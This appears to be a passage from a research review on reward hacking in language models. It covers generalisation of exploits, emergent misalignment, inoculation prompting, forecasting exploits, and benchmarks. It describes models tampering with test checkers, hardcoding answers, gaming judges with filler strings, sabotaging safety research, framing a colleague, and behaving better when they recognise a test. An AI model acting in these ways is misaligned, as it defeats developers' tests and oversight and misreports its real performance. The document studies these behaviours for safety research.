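Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues (2024) used eight sets of multiple-choice questions in what they describe as the first study of whether reward hacking generalises. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on four sets that involved familiar exploits such as sycophancy, and used the other four to test whether the model would do something more serious for a higher score. In each of 15 training rounds, the model wrote five answers to every training question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones.

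Exploitation rose to an average of 2.6 times its original rate on the four test sets. The rise ranged from 1 percentage point on the email assistant set to 19 points on the set about choosing code. The only baseline was the untrained model. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on exploits written by GPT-4 and compared them with both untrained models and models trained on honest answers. Exploitation was then 1.3 to 2.0 times the rate of the better baseline. The methods differ in other ways, so the stricter control may not be the only reason for the smaller effect.

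They also trained a model only on its own sycophantic answers. It scored higher on every other set except those about the email assistant and choosing code, which they considered least similar to sycophancy.

Taylor and colleagues extended this work in 2025 with School of Reward Hacks, the source of the recommendation letter full of superlatives. The dataset contains over a thousand short, harmless tasks, many unrelated to programming, with answers that exploit the scoring method. After fine-tuning on these answers, models exploited scoring methods more often on new tasks, including more realistic and more serious ones. Some models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to scoring.

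Khalifa and colleagues object that most of the demonstrations in School of Reward Hacks are deliberate exploits, which may not reflect how exploitation arises in real training. In the 2024 experiments, at least half of the training questions could be exploited. In tests on smaller models, Khalifa and colleagues kept the dataset at 2,000 solutions and varied the share that cheated. With 5% cheating solutions, exploitation began later during reinforcement learning than with 10% or 20%, and in two of the three models it levelled off at a lower rate. Results from datasets with many exploits therefore probably overstate how quickly exploitation would spread from a few cheating examples.

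### From exploits to wider misbehaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested transfer between much less similar behaviours. They taught a model ways to cheat on programming tests, either through hints in the prompt or by training it on synthetic documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on Anthropic's own programming tasks, where those methods worked. After the model learned to cheat, it sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow behaviour to general misbehaviour emergent misalignment.

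These behaviours earned no reward in the tests, so a taxonomy should record them as possible effects of a case, not as cases.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment on open models at the UK AI Security Institute. It included a control trained with the same reinforcement learning but with the exploits disabled. Most of the models learned to exploit the tests, but misalignment was inconsistent.

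When the models learned about the exploits only from documents, without hints in the prompt, the highest average misalignment score was 12.8%, from a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model. Most of it came from one scenario, in which the model works for a trading firm and can gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law. The model framed the colleague in 65% of runs, while the three other tests with published figures had rates between 2.5% and 5.5%. A second run with a different random seed gave 39% on the same scenario. The control model had also drifted slightly towards misalignment, which made it less certain how much of the increase was transfer from learning to exploit.

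In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that exploits were the main way to pass, and trained four or five copies of the model in each condition. Copies that learned to exploit the tests became more misaligned than copies trained on a version with the loopholes closed.

The spread nearly disappeared with inoculation prompting, which means stating in the training prompt that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The copies still learned to exploit the tests, but their misalignment scores were close to those of copies that had never learned to. MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported the same effect. Golechha and colleagues did not find it in the Olmo model they tested, where copies trained with inoculation prompts had the highest rates on two scenarios.

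Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same message before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as useful and acceptable. The model then described reward hacking more favourably, even when challenged. But after learning to exploit the tests, copies trained on the documents had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for copies without that training. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's association between reward hacking and misbehaviour instead of breaking it.

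Other documents, which linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, did have the intended effect. Copies of the model that learned to exploit the tests later expressed those views. How learning an exploit changes a model's other behavior therefore depends partly on what the model already associates with the exploit. A codebook that records only actions will miss these associations.

### General disposition or specific tricks

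These results may mean that a policy learns a general tendency to look for whatever the score fails to measure, or that it learns specific tricks and uses them wherever they fit. Wang and colleagues take the first view and describe individual exploits as instances of one strategy, in which the model treats the evaluator as separate from the task.

Transfer between code gaming and sycophancy is the strongest evidence for a disposition, because no trick for passing a test suite helps a model agree with a user. Without a control for honest training, though, some of that transfer could be a side effect of training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that, after training, their model reasoned more often about how its answers would be evaluated and what the user believed. Such reasoning would help with many exploits, so it could be either how a disposition spreads or just a broadly useful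 trick.

The learning of specific tricks better explains why the form of an exploit can depend on what the model has seen before. In Countdown-Code, the seven-billion-parameter model had seen o4-mini's cheating solutions and almost always replaced the checking function. A three-billion-parameter model that had not seen them cheated by changing the target number to one it could reach, and never touched the checking function. The models also differ in size, so the demonstrations may not be the only cause of the difference.

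Results from inoculation prompting also fit this reading. When Khalifa and colleagues told models about the loophole during training, the models exploited it nearly 100% of the time. Exploitation almost vanished once the researchers removed that instruction, whereas a disposition that had become independent of its context would have persisted.

The spread from Countdown to HumanEval is harder to interpret. Khalifa and colleagues attribute it to a disposition, because the models altered a checker in one setting and hardcoded answers in the other. But one of their HumanEval examples looks similar to the Countdown exploit. On Countdown, the model replaced the body of the checking function with a line that always returned "True". On HumanEval, it replaced the body of its own solution with a line that always returned 1, and added a comment about overriding the implementation to make the test pass.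 In another example, a different model listed each visible input with its expected answer, which does not resemble anything it had practised. Annotators could sort all the flagged solutions by whether they resemble a practised exploit and see which group is larger.

Both readings may be right under different conditions. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a few exploits will memorise them, because that is the simplest solution, while a model trained on many will learn to seek reward in general. Researchers could test this by training copies of a model on 1, 5 and 25 exploits with the same total number of rollouts, then giving them tasks whose exploits require a different action and depend on a different flaw.

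Researchers should count attempts as well as successes, and include some tasks that have no working exploit. On those tasks, a policy with a general disposition to exploit would probably keep searching, while a policy that has learned specific tricks would probably try the familiar ones and then stop. If most transfer comes from tricks, the action facet should predict which entries in the matrix are high. If it comes from a disposition, the ratios should be similar across actions, and the first exploit a policy learned would do little to predict which it will use next.

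## Testing transfer between models and reward designs

The transfer matrix describes one model before and after it learns an exploit. A laboratory planning a new training run has records of exploits by other models trained with other rewards, and it wants to predict which will recur. If the taxonomy is sound, knowing an exploit's category should improve that prediction. Nobody seems to have tested this fully, but several groups have tested parts of it.

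### The held-out test

Each forecast concerns a known exploit and a new training run. Coders assign the exploit's facets using a fixed version of the codebook before anyone looks at the new run's results. Two statistical models estimate the probability that the exploit will appear in the new run, for example in at least 5% of rollouts. One uses only the model being trained, the task and the optimisation settings, such as the number of rollouts and the learning rate. The other also uses the exploit's category.

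Researchers should hold out whole model families and whole reward designs. If the past data come from a Qwen model with four billion parameters and the test data come from one with 14 billion, the forecast may succeed only because the two models are so similar. Likewise, slightly rewording a judge's prompt does not create a new reward design. The hardest test holds out both the model family and the reward design.

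Log loss measures how good the probabilities were. For a forecast probability q, it is

L = −[y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q)],

where y is 1 if the exploit appeared and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.69. A forecast of 90% scores 0.11 if the exploit appears and 2.30 if it does not, so overconfidence is expensive. A category is useful if adding it lowers the average loss on the held-out runs.

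The numbers in this example are invented. In past runs, 40% of known exploits reappeared in a new run. The rate was 60% for exploits of open access and 20% for exploits of a gap in the reward. It was 45% for exploits visible in the output and 35% for those visible only in the log. Researchers forecast whether each of 20 exploits will reappear in a held-out model family. The task and settings are the same for all 20, so a forecast that ignores these categories is 40% for each exploit.

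Seven of the ten exploits that depend on open access appear, compared with two of the ten that depend on a gap. When the same twenty exploits are grouped by visibility, four of the ten visible in the output appear, compared with five of the ten visible only in the log.

| Information used | Forecasts | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model, task and optimisation | 40% for all | 0.693 |
| The same, plus flaw | 60% or 20% | 0.566 |
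| The same, plus visibility | 45% or 35% | 0.709 |

Visibility adds nothing here. The difference in the past data was due to chance, and using it makes the forecasts slightly worse.

The flaw facet could also turn out to be useless if it duplicates information about the task. If every open-access exploit came from programming and every gap from essay writing, a forecast based on the task would already give 60% and 20%. Knowing the flaw would add nothing, so the comparison has to include the task.

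Twenty forecasts are also too few to show which method is better. If two of the open-access exploits had not appeared and one more of the others had, the forecast without categories would have been more accurate.

### Separating the reward design from the model

An exploit can recur because different judges or checkers share a flaw, or because different models share a tendency. Researchers can address a shared flaw by improving the judge or checker, and a shared tendency by changing the model's training. They can tell the two causes apart with a crossed design, in which they train every model under every reward design. The table shows invented exploitation rates for two models and two judges.

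| Cause | Model A, judge 1 | Model A, judge 2 | Model B, judge 1 | Model B, judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in judge 1 | 40% | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Tendency in model A | 40% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Both are necessary | 40% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If all four rates were 40%, researchers could not identify the cause, because both judges might share the flaw and both models might share the tendency. They would then need to add a judge with the flaw repaired and a model that rarely produces the behaviour. Mahmoud and colleagues found stable proportions of rubric errors under two judges, but all four of their main runs started from the same model, so the cause of that stability is also unclear.

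With more models and designs, researchers can fit an equation for each category:

ln(r / (1 − r)) = μ + a_m + b_d + c_md.

Here r is the exploitation rate for model m under design d, μ is the overall level, a_m is the model's tendency to exploit, b_d is the effect of the design, and c_md is the effect specific to that pairing. Each pairing needs several runs to distinguish c_md from chance differences between runs. Four model families, four designs and three runs of each pairing make 48 runs.

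### Forecasting which judge error a policy will exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, come closest to this design. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, using seven different judges as the only source of reward, and tracked 14 families of worthless answers, including a lone bracket, the opener "Thought process:" and fake system notices.

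Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each pattern and how often the judge wrongly accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the 256 responses in each training step to get the pattern's exposure, the expected number of undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that the policy produces 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.04 × 0.6, or 6.1. A pattern that the policy produces 1.2% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.8. The policy should therefore exploit the 4% pattern first, even though the judge is more likely to accept the other.

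Without intervention, the model produced such patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore added the patterns to a short round of fine-tuning, in amounts that they rotated among three starting policies. This let them change the policy's tendency to produce the patterns without changing the judge.

Of the 36 main runs, 33 had added patterns and three were controls without them. Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 33 and in none of the controls. In all 12, the first pattern to spread was the one with the highest exposure. Ranking the patterns by the judge's error rate alone would have correctly predicted the first to spread in six of these runs, and ranking them by the policy's tendency alone in two. So both factors mattered, as in the last row of the table of invented rates.

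The method also worked on new judges. Three of the seven judges were held out for testing, and a threshold based on the other four correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs. Predictions recorded before training were right about which pattern would be exploited first in nine of ten further runs. All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, where an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times the advantage it did on easy ones.

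A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether it would be exploited. A judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, whereas the model it was built from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in only one.

Strings that a taxonomy classifies alike can have very different acceptance rates. Coders would give a lone bracket and "Thought process:" the same action, *omit*, and the same flaw, *misjudgement*. The judge with 97.9% accuracy accepted them at similar rates, 63% and 61%. But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer judge, accepted the bracket on 84.7% of problems and "Thought process:" on 3.2%. Even within one of the 14 families, the rate for a single string could differ from the family's average by up to 67 percentage points. The facets may still help to predict a policy's general behaviour, but they are too coarse to predict which string a particular judge will accept.

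This experiment did not hold out a model family. It used one small policy, and both that policy and at least five of the seven judges are Qwen models or descendants of one. It also scored rankings, not probabilities, so it gives no log loss.

A fuller version would be feasible for models of this size. The average run took 4.8 hours on one graphics processor, so 48 runs would take about 230 hours.

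### How far a forecast gets without categories

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) presents a simulator that predicts when exploitation will become dominant. The simulator labels each rollout only as correct, hacking or other, so its forecasts are a good example of what a taxonomy has to beat.

The simulator stores the probability of each label for every training problem. At each simulated step, it draws rollouts from these probabilities and calculates their advantages roughly as GRPO does. It then adjusts the probabilities for all problems, including those with no rollouts in that step. It learns the size of these adjustments from real training runs.

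Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B and used it to forecast the onset of hacking in eight training set-ups for the larger Qwen3-4B. In these runs, the policy could earn full reward by writing its own test function. The set-ups differed in problem order, rollouts per problem and learning rate. Onset was the first step at which at least half the rollouts were hacking. For comparison, they also predicted onset in five real runs of each set-up from five other real runs of the same set-up.

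| Measure | Simulator | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across set-ups | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss for early onsets (20th percentile) | 0.079 | 0.083 |

The simulator's largest errors in predicting the median onset were for the set-ups with 32 rollouts per problem (19.3%) and with the problems most prone to hacking placed last (18.1%). It was only slightly better than five real runs at predicting early onsets, and much worse for the set-up with 32 rollouts. Both methods had zero error for the set-up with a lower learning rate, probably because those runs never reached the 50% mark, in which case the researchers recorded the final step as the onset. Without that set-up, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

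The simulator needs a lot of information:

- labelled rollouts from every step of several earlier runs in the same environment
- many attempts by the new model at each problem before training (1,024 per problem in the main environment)
- the same pool of problems in the old and new runs

It therefore cannot predict exploitation under a new reward design. Deng and colleagues refitted it for a second environment, where policies hardcoded the visible examples, and they tested only one model family. Their hacking label is broader than the inclusion test because it covers failed attempts and correct solutions that come with weakened tests.

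The simulator could forecast the onset of hacking from the details of the set-up, though the share of hacking before training did not determine it. The onset came earlier with more rollouts per problem and when training started with easy problems. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four new problem orders, and in real training the onset came 96.6% later on average with these than with four ordinary orders.

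The simulator would also be convenient for testing a taxonomy, since it accepts any set of labels. Researchers could train in an environment that allows both *alter* and *fit*, then run one version of the simulator with a single hacking label and another with a separate label for each action. Before scoring, they would add the two actions' probabilities in the second version so that both versions forecast the same outcome. If the version with separate labels had a lower log loss, the categories would contain information about how exploitation spreads.

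### Rates by model, task and category

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from four companies on multi-step tasks that an agent could do honestly or by a shortcut, such as reading an answer file left near the task or inventing the results of a model it had never trained. Shortcut rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

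DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero, but its later training was mainly supervised fine-tuning, and its exploit rate was 0.6%. Thaman regards this as strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with exploitation, while *EvalSafetyGap* calls it suggestive. The more cautious reading seems right, because V3's fine-tuning, which R1-Zero lacked, may have suppressed exploits. In that case, reinforcement learning would not account for the whole difference.

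The size of the difference also depends on the tasks. On harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts, the rates were 3.9% and 22.3%. The gap between the models widened from 13.3 to 18.4 percentage points, but the ratio of the rates fell from 23 to about 6.

| Task family | V3 | R1-Zero | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | 0.4% | 12.1% | 4.2% | 7.5% |
| Log forensics | 0.8% | 14.0% | 7.8% | 13.2% |
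| Performance optimisation | 0.7% | 15.8% | 8.0% | 14.5% |
| Multi-file reconstruction | 0.5% | 13.5% | 5.5% | 10.2% |

In every task family, o3's rate is between 1.7 and 1.9 times o1's, so anyone who knew this ratio and o1's four rates could forecast o3's rates well without any categories. R1-Zero fits the pattern less well, at 1.8 to 2.9 times o1's rate. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) likewise found that exploitation by five models in two-player games depended mainly on which model was playing, and hardly at all on how the prompt described the opponent.

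Thaman sorts exploits into six categories. Sequence manipulation (skipping or faking a required step) makes up 31% of exploits across all models, leakage, which corresponds to *fetch*, 24%, and tampering, which corresponds to *alter*, 19%. The models' average exploitation rate was 4.6%. If the shares refer to the same runs, the three categories occurred in about 1.4%, 1.1% and 0.9% of runs. When a run fitted several categories, Thaman chose its main category using a fixed order with tampering at the top, so the shares depend partly on that order.

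For individual models, the paper names only the most common categories, which seem to vary with the type of training. Leakage is most common in V3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while sequence manipulation and tampering are most common in o1, o3, o4-mini and R1-Zero. But V3's rate of 0.6% probably reflects only one or two exploits.

The small rates are doubtful in any case. Thaman describes ten instances of each task family per model, which gives at most 60 separately scored steps. A single exploit would therefore produce a rate of at least about 1.7%, yet V3's rates for individual families are all below 1%. Either there were more runs than the paper describes or the rates are not simple proportions.

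The benchmark could still be a good test of the categories. Thaman tried four defences and found that restricting access to files reduced exploitation by 37%, while verifying each step reduced it by 32%. If the categories describe real differences, restricted access should mostly reduce leakage, and step verification should mostly reduce sequence manipulation. The paper gives only the overall reductions, but Thaman plans to release the logs, which would let other researchers check whether this happened.

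### The same loop in several models

Comparing finished models cannot show how a particular reward affects them. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested finished models and also trained smaller ones, using text versions of small grid games from 2017. Each game has an observed reward and a hidden reward that reflects the intended goal. In Boat Race, the agent earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the goal is to complete laps.

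Models that had not been trained on the game behaved very differently from one another. GPT-5-mini looped between two cells and got a hidden reward of 12.7, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and got 48.4. The prompt did not mention the goal, so some models might have failed because they misunderstood the task. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still less than half of what the Thinking version got without being told.

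They then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. All four scored poorly on both rewards before training, and afterwards moved back and forth over a single arrow tile. The two largest earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had earned an observed reward of 24 by completing laps as intended, so the observed reward barely distinguishes this exploit from the intended behaviour.

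The loop recurred at four model sizes, which suggests that the reward design causes it. However, the trained models all belong to one family, and the loop may be the first rewarded behaviour that such models try. Çağatan and Zhao report that the policies never sampled a full lap, so training had nothing better to reinforce. More precise credit for individual steps did not prevent the same kind of failure in two other games. Researchers could complete the crossed design by training a second model family and adding a version of the game that rewards only full laps.

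### A shared tendency to follow the grader

Some researchers have tried to measure a model's tendency directly instead of inferring it from exploits. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its o3 model increasingly reasoned about how tasks were graded or monitored during reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. The increase appeared on tests of both capability and alignment. On the alignment tests, the share of responses that mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Successful reward hacking during training remained very rare, however, so more reasoning about the grader does not necessarily mean more exploitation.

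What a model writes is also incomplete evidence of what drives its behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) details the experiment on conflicting preferences that Rogero summarised. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while in the other set these preferences were reversed. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed for the task.

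| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it believed the grader wanted far more than an earlier checkpoint's did. The checkpoints come from one training run, so other runs may not show the same increase.

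Højmark and colleagues also tested models from two other families, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained a copy of each on programming tasks, and both copies had learned to edit their tests. The new documents described a conflict over a harmless choice of coding style and did not mention tests. Even so, the grader's preference had more influence on the trained copies than on the originals. Its average effect rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

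The change in coding style is good evidence that exploitation can come with a broader tendency, because a trick for editing tests would not explain it. The tendency appeared in both model families but was much stronger in one. Both were trained with unit-test rewards, so the result does not show whether a judge or a length reward would have the same effect.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a related similarity across three model families. After instruction tuning, models with seven or eight billion parameters were better at predicting what a faulty evaluator would accept, with scores rising from 0.62 to 0.74 for Qwen, 0.60 to 0.68 for OLMo and 0.65 to 0.82 for Llama 3. The paper notes that safety training can keep a model from acting on this ability.

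The forecast that uses no categories could include such measurements as a property of the model, but they cannot replace categories. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the experiments with o3, points out that a model can exploit a reward through a narrow habit without considering the grader, and that a model that follows the grader may behave well. Knowing that a model follows its grader also does not tell an engineer whether to protect the tests or repair the rubric.

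### Few families, shared data and familiar tests

The size of a held-out test depends on the number of independent families and designs, not on the number of rollouts. Lyu and colleagues' 12 runs with exploitation produced hundreds of thousands of responses but started from only three policies. If a useless category has an even chance of lowering the log loss in each family, it will lower it in all four of four held-out families one time in 16. With six families, the chance is one in 64. Researchers should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole families, because exploits within a family tend to rise and fall together.

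Company names are a poor way to define model families. One of the judges that Lyu and colleagues used, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, is a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's outputs, so it belongs to both families. In Countdown-Code, the form of the exploit differed between models that had seen another company's cheating solutions and a model that had not. Models that learned from the same teacher should therefore be held out together, but this often can't be done reliably because developers seldom publish their training data. Models can also learn about exploits from published descriptions, so the same exploit may appear in unrelated families even when their own rewards have no flaw.

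Models may also recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues used fine-tuning because models were suspicious when the prompt stated the grader's preference. GPT-5.5, for example, treated the conflict between user and grader as a test and wrote the code that the user would prefer. Descriptions of the games Çağatan and Zhao used have been public for years, so they left the goals and rules out of their prompts, though a model could still recognise the grids.

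If a model recognizes a test and behaves well only for that reason, a category can look as if it does not transfer. Keeping test items private, as Gray Swan does, reduces this problem. Researchers can also write a new version of each public test with the same flaw but a different story, file names and layout. If a model exploits the new version much more often than the public one, they should exclude its results on the public test from the log loss.
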